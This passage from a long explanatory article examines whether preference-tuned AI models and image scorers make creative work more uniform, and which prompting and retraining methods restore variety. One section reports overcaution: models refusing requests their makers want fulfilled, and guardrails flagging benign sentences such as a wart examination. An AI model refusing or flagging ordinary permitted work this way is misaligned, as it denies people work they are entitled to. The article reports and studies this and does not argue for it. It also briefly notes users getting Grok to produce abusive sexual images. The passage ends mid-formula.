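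Some of the models' flatness is a default that instructions can change. When Sui and colleagues gave a model a detailed plan for each story, including what to withhold from the reader, the gap between its stories and *The New Yorker*'s shrank by about half. This doesn't show where the default came from, because the main comparison included no base models. In small poetry contests run by West and Potts, judges found the base model's poems the most original but never the most pleasant, which hints that training for approval contributes.

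### When a popular score overrides the prompt

The evidence about approval is stronger for image generators, because researchers can compare some of them before and after tuning on a known score. Aesthetic scorers are models that predict how attractive people will find a picture. Developers use them to choose training pictures, reward a generator during training and rank finished generators.

One widely used scorer, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, rates pictures from 1 to 10. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and Sap (2026) examined how it selected about 1.2 billion images from a much larger collection. Developers have used data chosen this way to train generators such as Stable Diffusion. Taylor and colleagues object to using one measure of beauty for everyone and argue that the predictor reinforces the "imperial and male gazes" of Western art history.

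The same scorer can also provide rewards during training. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes a method that gives no reward to pictures that stray too far from the prompt. One version also raises the reward for pictures the scorer rates above a reference picture and lowers it for those rated below. If a user asks for something ugly, a picture that closely matches the request could therefore earn a lower reward than a prettier one that only roughly fits.

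Other scorers, such as the recent HPSv3, learn from people's choices between pictures, much as reward models for text do. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that HPSv3's raters first had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and that its developers trained it only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. When raters disagree, pooling their choices can let the majority win, but discarding those pairs removes the disagreement from the training data altogether.

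These scorers can also learn preferences that have nothing to do with the prompt. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested scorers on 16,000 edited portraits with the caption "a photo of a face". Those trained on human choices favoured attractive faces, as individual raters had.

Guo and colleagues tested prompts for unattractive images. They took 300 ordinary captions and added features that people usually rate badly, such as poor lighting, distorted objects or negative emotions. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its altered version. The scorers had to pick the picture that better fitted the altered caption, and the researchers compared the scorers' choices with those of a large AI model whose judgements agreed well with people's.

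A separate test paired pictures of happy faces with versions edited to look angry, afraid or sad. Each prompt described the negative emotion, so a scorer should have given the edited face the higher score. The table shows how often three systems did so. BLIP is an older model that matches pictures with text and has no training on aesthetic preferences.

| Test | HPSv3 | ImageReward | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
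| Unattractive features | 38% | 76% | 97% |
| Anger | 19% | 55% | 96% |
| Fear | 32% | 49% | 79% |
| Sadness | 44% | 77% | 95% |

BLIP's results suggest that the prompts weren't too hard to understand. HPSv3 was by far the most biased scorer. PickScore, which was also trained on people's choices, got 85% right on the prompts with unattractive features, about the same as GPT-5. So training on people's choices doesn't always make a scorer ignore the prompt, though the text-matching models did better than all the preference-trained ones.

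HPSv3 treats some human art similarly. Guo and colleagues gave it 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur, grain or extreme exposure, along with clean generated pictures of the same subjects. Although the prompt asked for the effects, HPSv3 rated the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. It scored Edvard Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23, while polished AI pictures often score between 10 and 15.

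A low score for *The Scream* does no harm by itself, since a scorer that predicts what most people find pretty may be working as intended. Problems arise when developers train a generator on that score. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux Dev tuned further for following the prompt and for general beauty, as scored by HPSv2.1. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's picture for the altered prompt fitted that prompt no better than its picture for the original caption did.

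DanceFlux also lost much of its ability to draw negative emotions on request. On a scale where 1 means that BLIP fully recognises the requested emotion, its angry faces scored 0.27, compared with 0.51 for Flux Dev. Its happy faces scored 0.61, compared with 0.50 for Flux Dev. The prompts named the emotion, so the low score for anger shows that the model became harder to steer, not just more cheerful by default.

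This isn't inevitable, however. Another version, Flux Krea, starts from a less heavily tuned model and aims at its own developers' taste rather than general appeal. It scored 0.65 for anger. Google's Nano Banana scored 0.84 and also made the most convincing unattractive pictures. A version of Stable Diffusion tuned on PickScore showed no significant fall in how often it followed the altered prompts. The damage seems to depend on which score developers use and how strongly they tune for it. These exceptions are especially useful because Guo and colleagues wrote their paper to argue against universal standards of beauty.

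### What company rules forbid

Written rules can exclude very popular content. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that the leading pornography site had 3.3 billion page views in February 2026, compared with 1.2 billion for Netflix. If companies gave the largest audience what it wanted, their chatbots would probably write erotica.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public guide to how its models should behave, barred them from producing erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, or extreme gore. It made an exception for scientific, historical, news, artistic and other contexts where such content is appropriate, but the exception does not cover all fiction. In one worked example, a user asks for a steamy story about sex on a train. The approved answer is suggestive, and an explicit one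 breaks the rule.

The rule on gore and erotica doesn't forbid grief, cruelty or an unhappy ending, so it would allow the novelist's story about the drowning boy. If ChatGPT kept having the boy rescued, that rule wouldn't be the reason.

An older version of Anthropic's usage policy went further on violence, barring content that depicted sexual violence as well as "graphic violence or gratuitous gore". Taken literally, that would exclude passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. A revised policy, announced in *Usage policy update* (2025), took effect that September. A clause from Anthropic's 2026 policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), forbids sexualising minors even in fiction or roleplay.

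Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI relaxed its limits on sexual and violent content in February 2025, calling this a move away from "AI paternalism". In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further, announcing that verified adults would be able to generate erotica. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

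OpenAI had serious reasons to hesitate. Axios reports that its age-estimation system was wrong more than 10% of the time. If a service mistook a tenth of ten million users under 18 for adults, a million children could get access to explicit chats. Investors were also alarmed after users got xAI's Grok to generate child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

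Some of these dangers apply much less to a novelist working on a sex scene than to a lonely teenager in a long roleplay. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles from December 2025 under which the assistant should refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with users aged 13 to 17. Separate rules for adults work only if OpenAI can tell which users are adults.

Strict rules at the largest companies would not necessarily remove erotica from AI-made culture as a whole. Tracey Follows, a futurist interviewed by Axios, expects smaller specialist companies to supply it, much as small presses publish books that conglomerates turn down. That would preserve some variety across the market, but writers who use a mainstream assistant would still face its limits.

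### Flags that go beyond the rules

Models can also refuse requests that their makers want them to fulfill. OpenAI's *Model Spec* counts refusing to explain sexual intercourse in a medical context as a failure, along with refusing to roast a balding computer science professor who asks for it. These examples illustrate the behavior OpenAI wants, but they don't measure how often its models wrongly refuse.

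The audit by Stranisci and colleagues gives some evidence that safety systems flag too much. Their two students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that guardrails flagged. One guardrail, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, marked a description of how doctors examine warts as "controversial" because it might involve unethical acts. All three guardrails flagged a partisan complaint about immigration and voter registration, which one student wanted to keep as a political point of view.

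This is weak evidence of how often chatbots refuse legitimate fiction. The guardrails were tested on single sentences without the surrounding text, and some of the students' decisions were debatable. For example, they wanted to keep some advertisements for sex workers, partly so that sex workers would remain visible in the data. Each guardrail flagged only about 1.5% to 4.2% of the sentences that no data filter had flagged. A low rate could still cause trouble for a novelist, since a long manuscript contains thousands of sentences and a crime novel has more alarming ones than most books.

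## Does work made with AI become more alike?

People who write with a model's help can ignore or rewrite its suggestions, so a repetitive model makes their work more alike only if enough of its text or ideas remain in the finished pieces. In one experiment, GPT-4o's suggestions made Indian and American writers' texts more similar to each other, but the experiment did not include an untuned model for comparison.

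### Essays written with a base model and a tuned one

Padmakumar and He made that comparison in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023). They hired 38 experienced writers through the freelance site Upwork and collected 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. With either model, writers could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, and they accepted one about 70% of the time.

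A language model then reduced each essay to its main points, and Padmakumar and He measured how much these overlapped in wording.

| | Alone | With base GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text from the model | none | 36% | 32% |
| Average similarity of main points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Main points that were distinct | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Five-word phrases that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

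Writing with base GPT-3 made no significant difference to how similar the essays were. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written with base GPT-3 or without AI, though their average similarity was only about 8% higher than that of essays written without AI. The phrase "selfish to pursue risky sports" appeared 11 times in the InstructGPT essays, while no five-word phrase appeared more than seven times in the essays written without AI.

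Both models supplied about a third of the text, so AI use alone can't explain the difference. InstructGPT's five suggestions also resembled one another nearly twice as much as GPT-3's. Writers' own points were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3, so the added similarity came from the suggestions they accepted.

This is good evidence that post-training can make people's finished work more alike, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which in some later models removed more variety than preference tuning did. OpenAI also built this version of InstructGPT on a newer base model than the GPT-3 used for the other essays. Both models are long retired, but researchers could repeat the experiment with the saved versions of Olmo 3 from different stages of its training.

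### Better stories that resemble each other

Most other experiments compare people who have a fully trained assistant with people who have none. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) is an early and much-cited example, in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone. The others could ask GPT-4 for three-sentence starting ideas. Half of them could get one idea, and the rest could get up to five.

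Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided ones, and 9.0% higher for "usefulness", which covered how well a story suited its readers and whether it could become a publishable book.

The stories were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of its group rose by 0.87 points when the writer could request one idea and by 0.72 points when the limit was five. Doshi and Hauser describe these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among unaided stories, which doesn't mean that the stories became 10.7% more alike. Allowing five ideas instead of one restored little variety, presumably because the same model produced all five.

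The stories could score higher for novelty while becoming more alike because each rater read only six of them. A rater who saw one of GPT-4's plots may well have found it new.

Writers who scored low on a creativity test gained most from the AI's ideas, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing. Yet the most creative writers asked for ideas about as often as everyone else. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by taking the help but their work as a whole becomes less varied.

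### How large the effect is across studies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. Work made with AI showed a small but statistically significant increase in similarity, and publication bias didn't explain it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect size as *d* = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random AI-assisted piece would be more typical of its group than a random unassisted piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

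*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that AI increased similarity most when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. People may rely more on a chatbot's predictable suggestions on such problems than when they list creative uses for a paperclip. Few of the studies it analyzed covered music or tools other than language models. Because the analysis compares AI with no AI, it can't show how much of the effect comes from approval training.

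### Who supplies the idea

How varied people's work is seems to depend a great deal on whether an assistant suggests what to write or just helps with the wording. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors and explain them. Some worked alone, some received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation, and the rest thought of their own metaphor and then had AI help with the explanation. The table shows how close the metaphors were, on average, to the centre of their group, so a higher number means less variety.

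| Source of the metaphor | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| The writer, without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| The writer, with AI help on the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggestions | 0.457 | 0.451 |

AI suggestions made the metaphors more alike, while AI help with wording the explanations left the metaphors about as varied as before. But when Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors and explanations together, writers who had help only with wording also produced more similar work than unaided writers, because the assistant had made their prose more alike.

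Without AI, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers, perhaps because they drew on expressions from other languages. With AI suggestions, the gap in variety shrank from 0.024 to 0.006. Dong and Yakura conclude that the suggestions erased the advantage of a more diverse group. However, the change was not statistically significant in their own test, so it could be due to chance.

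They also simulated each participant by giving three models a description of that person's background, including age, education and first language, and having them do the same tasks in character. The answers from every simulated group were less varied than those from any human group, including the people who used AI suggestions. When all answers were in English, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 75% of the variety of people working alone. At the highest randomness setting, GPT-4o mini gave more varied answers than any other simulation, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

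As in the story experiment, individual writers' incentives work against variety. A separate panel gave higher creativity ratings to writers who had used AI suggestions, so a writer who wants good ratings has a reason to let the model choose the metaphor.

### After people stop using AI

These effects may last after people stop using the chatbot, which would make them matter more. De Rooij and Biskjaer looked at the few studies that gave participants a new task afterwards, and the participants' work still seemed to be more alike. Dolan quotes De Rooij and Biskjaer calling the evidence "preliminary".

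*When ChatGPT is Gone* (2024), an experiment by Qinghan Liu and colleagues, followed 61 college students. Those who used ChatGPT produced more creative ideas over five days. When they worked without it on the seventh day and again a month later, their creativity fell back to its earlier level, but their ideas remained more alike than those of students who had never used it. The sample was small, and the students may simply have remembered similar suggestions, which psychologists call fixation, without any deeper change in how they think.

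Padmakumar and He found no such carry-over within a session, since the text their writers typed themselves stayed as varied as before. But there is some evidence of carry-over in vocabulary. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Yakura and others, which found that words that ChatGPT uses especially often became more common in unscripted academic speech on podcasts after its release. The speakers may have picked up these words from other people rather than directly from ChatGPT.

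### Writing before and after ChatGPT

Researchers can't control who uses AI outside the laboratory, so studies there mostly compare writing from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) did this with Reddit stories, local US news and abstracts of computer science papers. It scored the complexity of each text and measured how widely the scores varied within each month.

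*Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Nature Asia's *Writing tools make language more similar* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, about 780,000 of which come from the comparison over time. The paper also reports a separate experiment in which three models rewrote 2,000 Reddit stories and abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, and the variance of writing complexity fell by 21–50%.

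In the rewriting experiment, variance fell in most combinations of model, instruction and type of text. It halved when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit stories, but rose by 23% when the same model corrected the grammar of abstracts. The texts kept nearly all their meaning, so the models mainly made the style more uniform. How much this affects real writing depends on how often people let a model rewrite a whole text and keep the result.

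In a related test, Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess people's traits from their writing. Accuracy fell by about six points on average after an AI model rewrote the texts, though it stayed above chance. The programs became more likely to mistake Republicans for Democrats and younger writers for older ones. Some loss was likely anyway, because their training data included no rewritten text.

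The trends over time are harder to interpret. Variance declined after ChatGPT's release in all three collections, but each has a complication:

- The abstracts had been growing more alike since at least 2018. By the researchers' estimate, the decline became nearly three times as steep after ChatGPT.
- In local news, variance dropped abruptly at the launch, before many reporters could have adopted the tool. Changes in the share of AI-written articles didn't predict later changes in variance.
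- On Reddit, AI use did predict variance, in a model that looked back 20 months. That model fitted about 40 coefficients to roughly 60 months of data, so it could easily have picked up a coincidence.

Kosch and colleagues found much less convergence in a longer record. They analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. The prose became denser and harder to read, but the change in word choice began before ChatGPT was released. Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence rhythm did not become more uniform. Papers can use a wide vocabulary and still resemble each other, so the more relevant measure is how many phrases different papers share. That number began to rise in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and was back at its historical level by 2026.

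The papers come from a single field, and CHI's reviewers and word limits may have kept them similar long before AI. Still, someone looking only at 2021 to 2025 might have attributed to ChatGPT a rise in similarity that started without it and then disappeared.

### The spread of AI's favourite words

The evidence is clearer for individual words. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini the first half of up to 100,000 news sentences per language, all written before ChatGPT's release, and compared its endings with the originals. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings, compared with 16 of the originals. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

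Juzek then tracked each language's 20 most overused words in real news. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while a set of comparison words became 4.5% less common. The change ranged from an 89% rise in Romanian to a 33% fall in Persian. The mix of news sites in the data also changed over time, and Juzek could not adjust for this.

Twenty words make up very little of any language, and the average rise for the top 50 was only 9.9%. Juzek doesn't claim that the languages are becoming more similar overall. Preference tuning is one suspected source of the words that models overuse, but this study didn't compare stages of training.

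In Korean news, the 20 words became 22% less common. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports a change in the other direction in Korean academic writing. A word meaning "mere" appeared in roughly 12% of abstracts in 2026, about 11 times the share predicted by the trend up to 2022. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different word lists and Juzek's data stop in 2024. Academics may also rely on AI more than journalists do.

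### Books on Amazon

The main studies of books measure how many come out and how well they do, but not how varied they are.

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that the number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. An AI detector run on 1,000-word previews flagged over half of the 2025 releases. Few people seem to read most of these books. In one sample, AI books averaged 5.9 customer ratings each, compared with 81.9 for human-written ones, though the AI books were also newer.

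Even so, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the total benefit to readers by about 7% in 2025, because a few of the many new titles found an audience. Authors who were publishing before ChatGPT didn't cut back. The estimate is weak evidence about variety, because it is based on how many people use each book, not what is in it. A popular near-copy of an existing romance would count as a gain just as a new kind of novel would.

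*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu et al., 2026) studied the full text of 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published. An AI detector estimated that a fifth of them were more than 25% AI-written. These books made up about 12% of sales around launch, but their share of all sales in the sample grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. They also took a growing share of the top sales ranks.

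Revenue per book fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of the eight genres, even among books with no detectable AI text. Established authors may therefore be publishing as much as before and earning less from each book. If that continues, some could stop writing, and readers would lose whatever was distinctive about their work.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for rare expressions that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. Among the bestselling books, those with substantial AI text contained more of these expressions than those with none. This suggests that the books with AI text reproduce distinctive language from particular books as well as stock phrases. But it doesn't show that AI novels resemble each other, since each could reproduce language from different sources. A direct test would compare the plots and characters of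 new novels in each genre from year to year.

### When models feed on each other's output

AI-generated pictures became more alike in an experiment that involved no people. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (January 2026), Arend Hintze and colleagues had one model draw a picture from a written prompt and another describe the picture. The description became the next prompt, and the cycle ran 100 times. They did this 700 times from varied starting points. The pictures ended up as what the researchers call "visual elevator music", with variations on 12 themes, including stormy lighthouses, city streets at night and grand interiors.

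The loop probably loses details the way a game of telephone does. A short description leaves out most of the picture, the image generator fills the gaps with something common, and nothing in the loop restores what was lost. If an unusual detail has a 95% chance of surviving each cycle, its chance of surviving 100 cycles is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

The loop shows what two models do when nobody intervenes, which is a useful warning for anyone planning to automate a chain of creative work. Outside the loop, people can restore variety. They get bored with repeated images, return to old books, add their own experiences and pay for work that surprises them. A person using an image generator can also reject a dull picture and start again.

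Hintze's study doesn't show what happens when developers train new models on old models' output, because its models didn't learn between cycles. People also distort what they pass on. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution, and Joseph Stubbersfield found that when ChatGPT retold stories in a chain, it tended to keep the same kinds of content as people do, such as threats and social information.

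### Why culture might stay varied

Nature's *Bland new world* (2026) reports researchers' worries that generative AI is making culture and thinking more uniform. There are also reasons to expect more variety, at least in what people make.

AI lets more people finish and publish something. Suppose one book in 1,000 is unlike anything before it, and AI halves that rate. If the number of new books triples from 100,000 a month to 300,000, the number of unusual ones still rises from 100 to 150. The average book is less original, but readers who look for original books have more to choose from. Waldfogel made this argument about cheap digital production, but AI can suggest the plot, while a tool like a digital camera can't.

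Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee reported something similar in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), a study of more than four million artworks on an online platform. After artists adopted image generators, the subjects of their average work became less novel, while the subjects of their most novel work became more novel. Visual style became less novel in both their average and most novel work. Reimers and Waldfogel also cite a study by Goldberg and Lam of a large marketplace for stock images, where generative AI increased the variety of images on sale but sharply reduced the output of images made without it.

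It isn't clear that the same is happening with books. The increase in new titles did not make the 200 most-read releases in each Amazon category and month any more popular. But popularity is a poor measure of originality, because an unusual book might well have few readers. Such books may also be harder to find among three times as many titles.

Writers can also react against AI. Kosch and colleagues found that words typical of AI, such as "delve", peaked in CHI papers around 2024 and then faded. They cite earlier research in which some of these words declined soon after people began to recognise them as signs of ChatGPT. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) studies such avoidance as a way AI can change language without anyone copying AI. Nature's *AI can 'same-ify' human expression* reports that some writers have kept distinctive styles, perhaps because they value authenticity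 over efficiency.

The decline of "delve" doesn't prove that writers are resisting AI's influence, because newer models may use the word less and people may delete it from model-written text. Avoidance can also make prose more alike if thousands of writers drop the same words and punctuation for fear of sounding like a chatbot.

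## Can prompting or retraining restore variety?

A writer who deletes "delve" from a model's draft changes the wording but not the ideas. Getting different ideas requires a different prompt or a differently trained model. Prompting might be enough, since tuned models can often still produce unusual answers when pushed to. But people who never change a prompt benefit only if a company designs its product or trains its model to encourage such answers.

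### Why raising the temperature does so little

The most familiar remedy is to raise a setting called temperature. To choose each token, a model scores every candidate, divides the scores by the temperature T, and turns the results into probabilities. A candidate that scores g points more than another is exp(g/T) times as likely to be chosen, so a higher temperature gives unlikely candidates a better chance.

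After tuning, the gaps can be very large. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee found gaps of more than 14 points between GPT-4o's top two answers to some simple requests. At a temperature of 1, a gap that size gives odds of over a million to one in favor of the top answer. At 2, the highest setting available, the odds are still about 1,100 to one. A 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17.

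Raising the temperature makes the text incoherent long before other answers can compete with the favourite, because it also affects every other token, including those where only one candidate makes sense. Suppose the right word scores 20 points more than each of 100,000 nonsensical ones. At a temperature of 1, the nonsensical words have a combined probability of 0.02%. At 1.5, that rises to 14%, or about one word in seven, while an answer 14 points behind the favourite is still about 11,000 times less likely than the favourite.

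Experiments with stories show the same pattern. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) tested seven temperatures from almost zero to 2 and found only a weak decline in the stories' similarity to a reference story as temperature rose. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested temperatures of 3 and 5 on an openly released model, GPT-OSS-120B, and limited nonsense by allowing only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step. They measured variety only among answers that an AI judge rated at least nearly as good as the model's usual ones. By that measure, story variety fell from 5.25 at a temperature of 1 to 3.07 at the mildest of the higher settings and 0.03 at the harshest.

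Preference tuning seems to weaken the effect of temperature. Thennal D K and Hatzel raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 for versions of Olmo 3. For the version with only supervised fine-tuning, the share of comparisons in which a story's closest match came from the same version fell from 99% to 77%. For later versions, the share hardly changed. Users can't change the temperature of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT 5.5 when the model reasons before answering.

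### Asking for five answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias, also proposed verbalised sampling as a way round it. The user prompts the model for five responses, each with a numerical probability, and the user or a program then draws one. In a stricter version, the user requests only responses with probabilities below 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives its most typical answer to whatever the prompt requests. If the prompt requests one joke, the model gives the typical joke, but if it requests a spread of jokes, the model gives a typical spread, which may resemble the one the base model learned. When the researchers asked directly for a US state, models kept naming California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, those probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training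 text.

Verbalised sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests across poems, stories and jokes, as measured with embeddings. When the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 wrote poems after preference tuning, verbalised sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's variety, while direct requests kept 23.8%. These percentages come from one family of models on one task.

Some of the new variety was in the ideas. When asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model repeatedly wrote about a woman called Elara vanishing from her partner's home. With verbalised sampling, it wrote about a friend announcing by email that he is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

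People also noticed the difference when Zhang and colleagues asked them to rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list achieved nearly all the gain. Later tests raise more doubt about whether the probabilities matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalised sampling performed about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. Geng and colleagues found that plain lists often beat every earlier method they tried, including on Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. They suspect this is because they tuned the list length and collected up to 512 answers per prompt, far more than earlier studies did. Much of the benefit may come from the model having its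 previous answers in context as it writes the next one.

The method also needs a capable model. In Zhang's tests, larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones and lost less quality. Very long lists made the answers worse. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tried the published prompt on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. In 46 of 100 tests, every probability in the list was zero.

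The random draw matters as well, because even a good list adds little variety if everyone who reads it picks the same favourite.

### Different wording or different ideas?

Two studies of prompting seem to contradict each other. Schaeffer and colleagues found that simple rewording of prompts reliably increased measured variety, while Thennal D K and Hatzel found that models wrote similar stories even when explicitly told to be different.

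Besides a plain request for metaphors, Schaeffer's team tried five other wordings. One told the model to work out what most language models would say and then do something else. The most effective told the model it was a poet "known for startling, unexpected imagery". It raised the effective rank of the pooled answers, a measure of how many directions their embeddings spread in, from 44 to 120. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because this prompt produced the shortest ones.

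Thennal D K and Hatzel had models take turns writing stories for the same prompt. Each model saw all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and had to write a story as different from them as possible. Each model's stories became less like its own earlier ones, but the models' stories were still much closer to one another than to stories by people.

The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Schaeffer's team compared each model's output with its own output under a plainer prompt. Thennal D K and Hatzel tested whether a model's story was closer to another model's story or to a person's, which can miss a real increase in variety. Suppose the distance between two models' stories doubles from 1 to 2, while a person's story stays 5 away from both. Each model's story is still closer to the other model's than to the person's, so the test result doesn't change.

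The tasks also differ in how much has to change to produce variety. A new image is enough to make a one-sentence metaphor different, but a story can move from a village to a space station and keep the same plot.

When Schaeffer's team counted ideas instead of measuring embeddings, the conflict mostly disappeared. The effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, which could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that an AI model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%, and those might be original or merely obscure. The team didn't test quality. So rewording the prompt probably makes the most common idea less dominant, but there is little evidence that it gives a model many more ideas.

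However, Thennal D K and Hatzel judged these stories with a small model whose judgments had matched those of human readers 77% of the time. The model was trained on stories written in the ordinary way, so it may be less reliable on stories written to be different.

A simpler test by Jang and colleagues suggests that telling a model what to avoid achieves so little because the model mostly switches to another favourite. They asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of tries. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of tries.

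### Where the randomness comes from

Jang and colleagues also told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the right percentages. Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.03 for descriptions and between 0.43 and 0.52 for separate answers, however they worded the instruction.

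A test on 100 public-opinion questions is more informative, because it is easy to describe a split that the prompt has just stated. When GPT-4o played 100 different Americans and answered once as each, 46% of its answers would have had to change to match the real survey, compared with 22% when it estimated the percentages directly. Grief-Albert and colleagues found a similar gap. Verbalised sampling works by asking the model for the whole range of answers, but something still has to draw an answer from that range.

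Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* describes a way for a model to make the random draw itself. The prompt tells it to write a random string of characters and then derive its answer from the string. This can work even if the model is bad at randomness, because biases in individual characters can cancel out. Suppose each character's numerical code is even 70% of the time, and the model answers "heads" when the codes add up to an even number. With one character, heads comes up 70% of the time. With ten independent characters, it comes up 50.005% of the time. The method fails if the model keeps writing the same string.

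Sakana AI reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 came close to true random sampling this way, and that the method also gave the most varied answers on a benchmark of open-ended requests. *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the paper behind the method, reports that it works best on highly capable models and improves as they reason for longer. That may be why Jang's team did not succeed when they asked GPT-4o to follow a sampling procedure step by step. The procedure relied on the model to produce a random number, and the numbers GPT-4o produced weren't random.

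However, a method that produces fair coin flips won't necessarily produce good stories. Geng and colleagues tested a related method in which the prompt supplies the random string and the model uses it to write a response. A string like "aYn67" gives the model very little to write about. On chat requests to Opus 4.8, this method was even less efficient than verbalised sampling at finding different answers.

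Their own method, Gacha Decoding, applies the randomness to ideas. For a story about a dog, the model first lists the decisions it has to make, such as the setting and the dog's role. It then lists options for the setting, and an outside random number generator picks one. The model lists roles that suit that setting, the generator picks again, and this continues until the model has a plan to write from. A story set in ancient Rome might then involve gladiators, who are unlikely to appear in a general list of plots.

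With 256 answers per chat request, this method made Opus 4.8's answers about seven times as varied as direct requests did. When the request was for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment, the method produced several in the second person, which no other method did. Variety fell by half when Opus, instead of the outside generator, chose from its own lists, because Opus kept picking options near the middle.

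For stories, the variety score covers features such as setting, main character and tone. The method varies these kinds of decisions, so the test favors it. Still, a new setting or narrator changes more than a story's wording. The method requires a much longer process for each answer, and an AI judge, not readers, decided which answers were good enough to count.

### Paying models to be different

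Retraining could change the default answer for everyone. GX-Chen and colleagues, who showed that the usual training objective favours collapse, propose rescaling the rewards, a method they call MARA. Under the formula for the optimum of ordinary training, an answer's starting probability p(y) is multiplied by exp(r(y)/β). MARA takes one common, good answer as an anchor, a, and gives every other good answer the score

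r(a) + β × log(p(a)/p(y))

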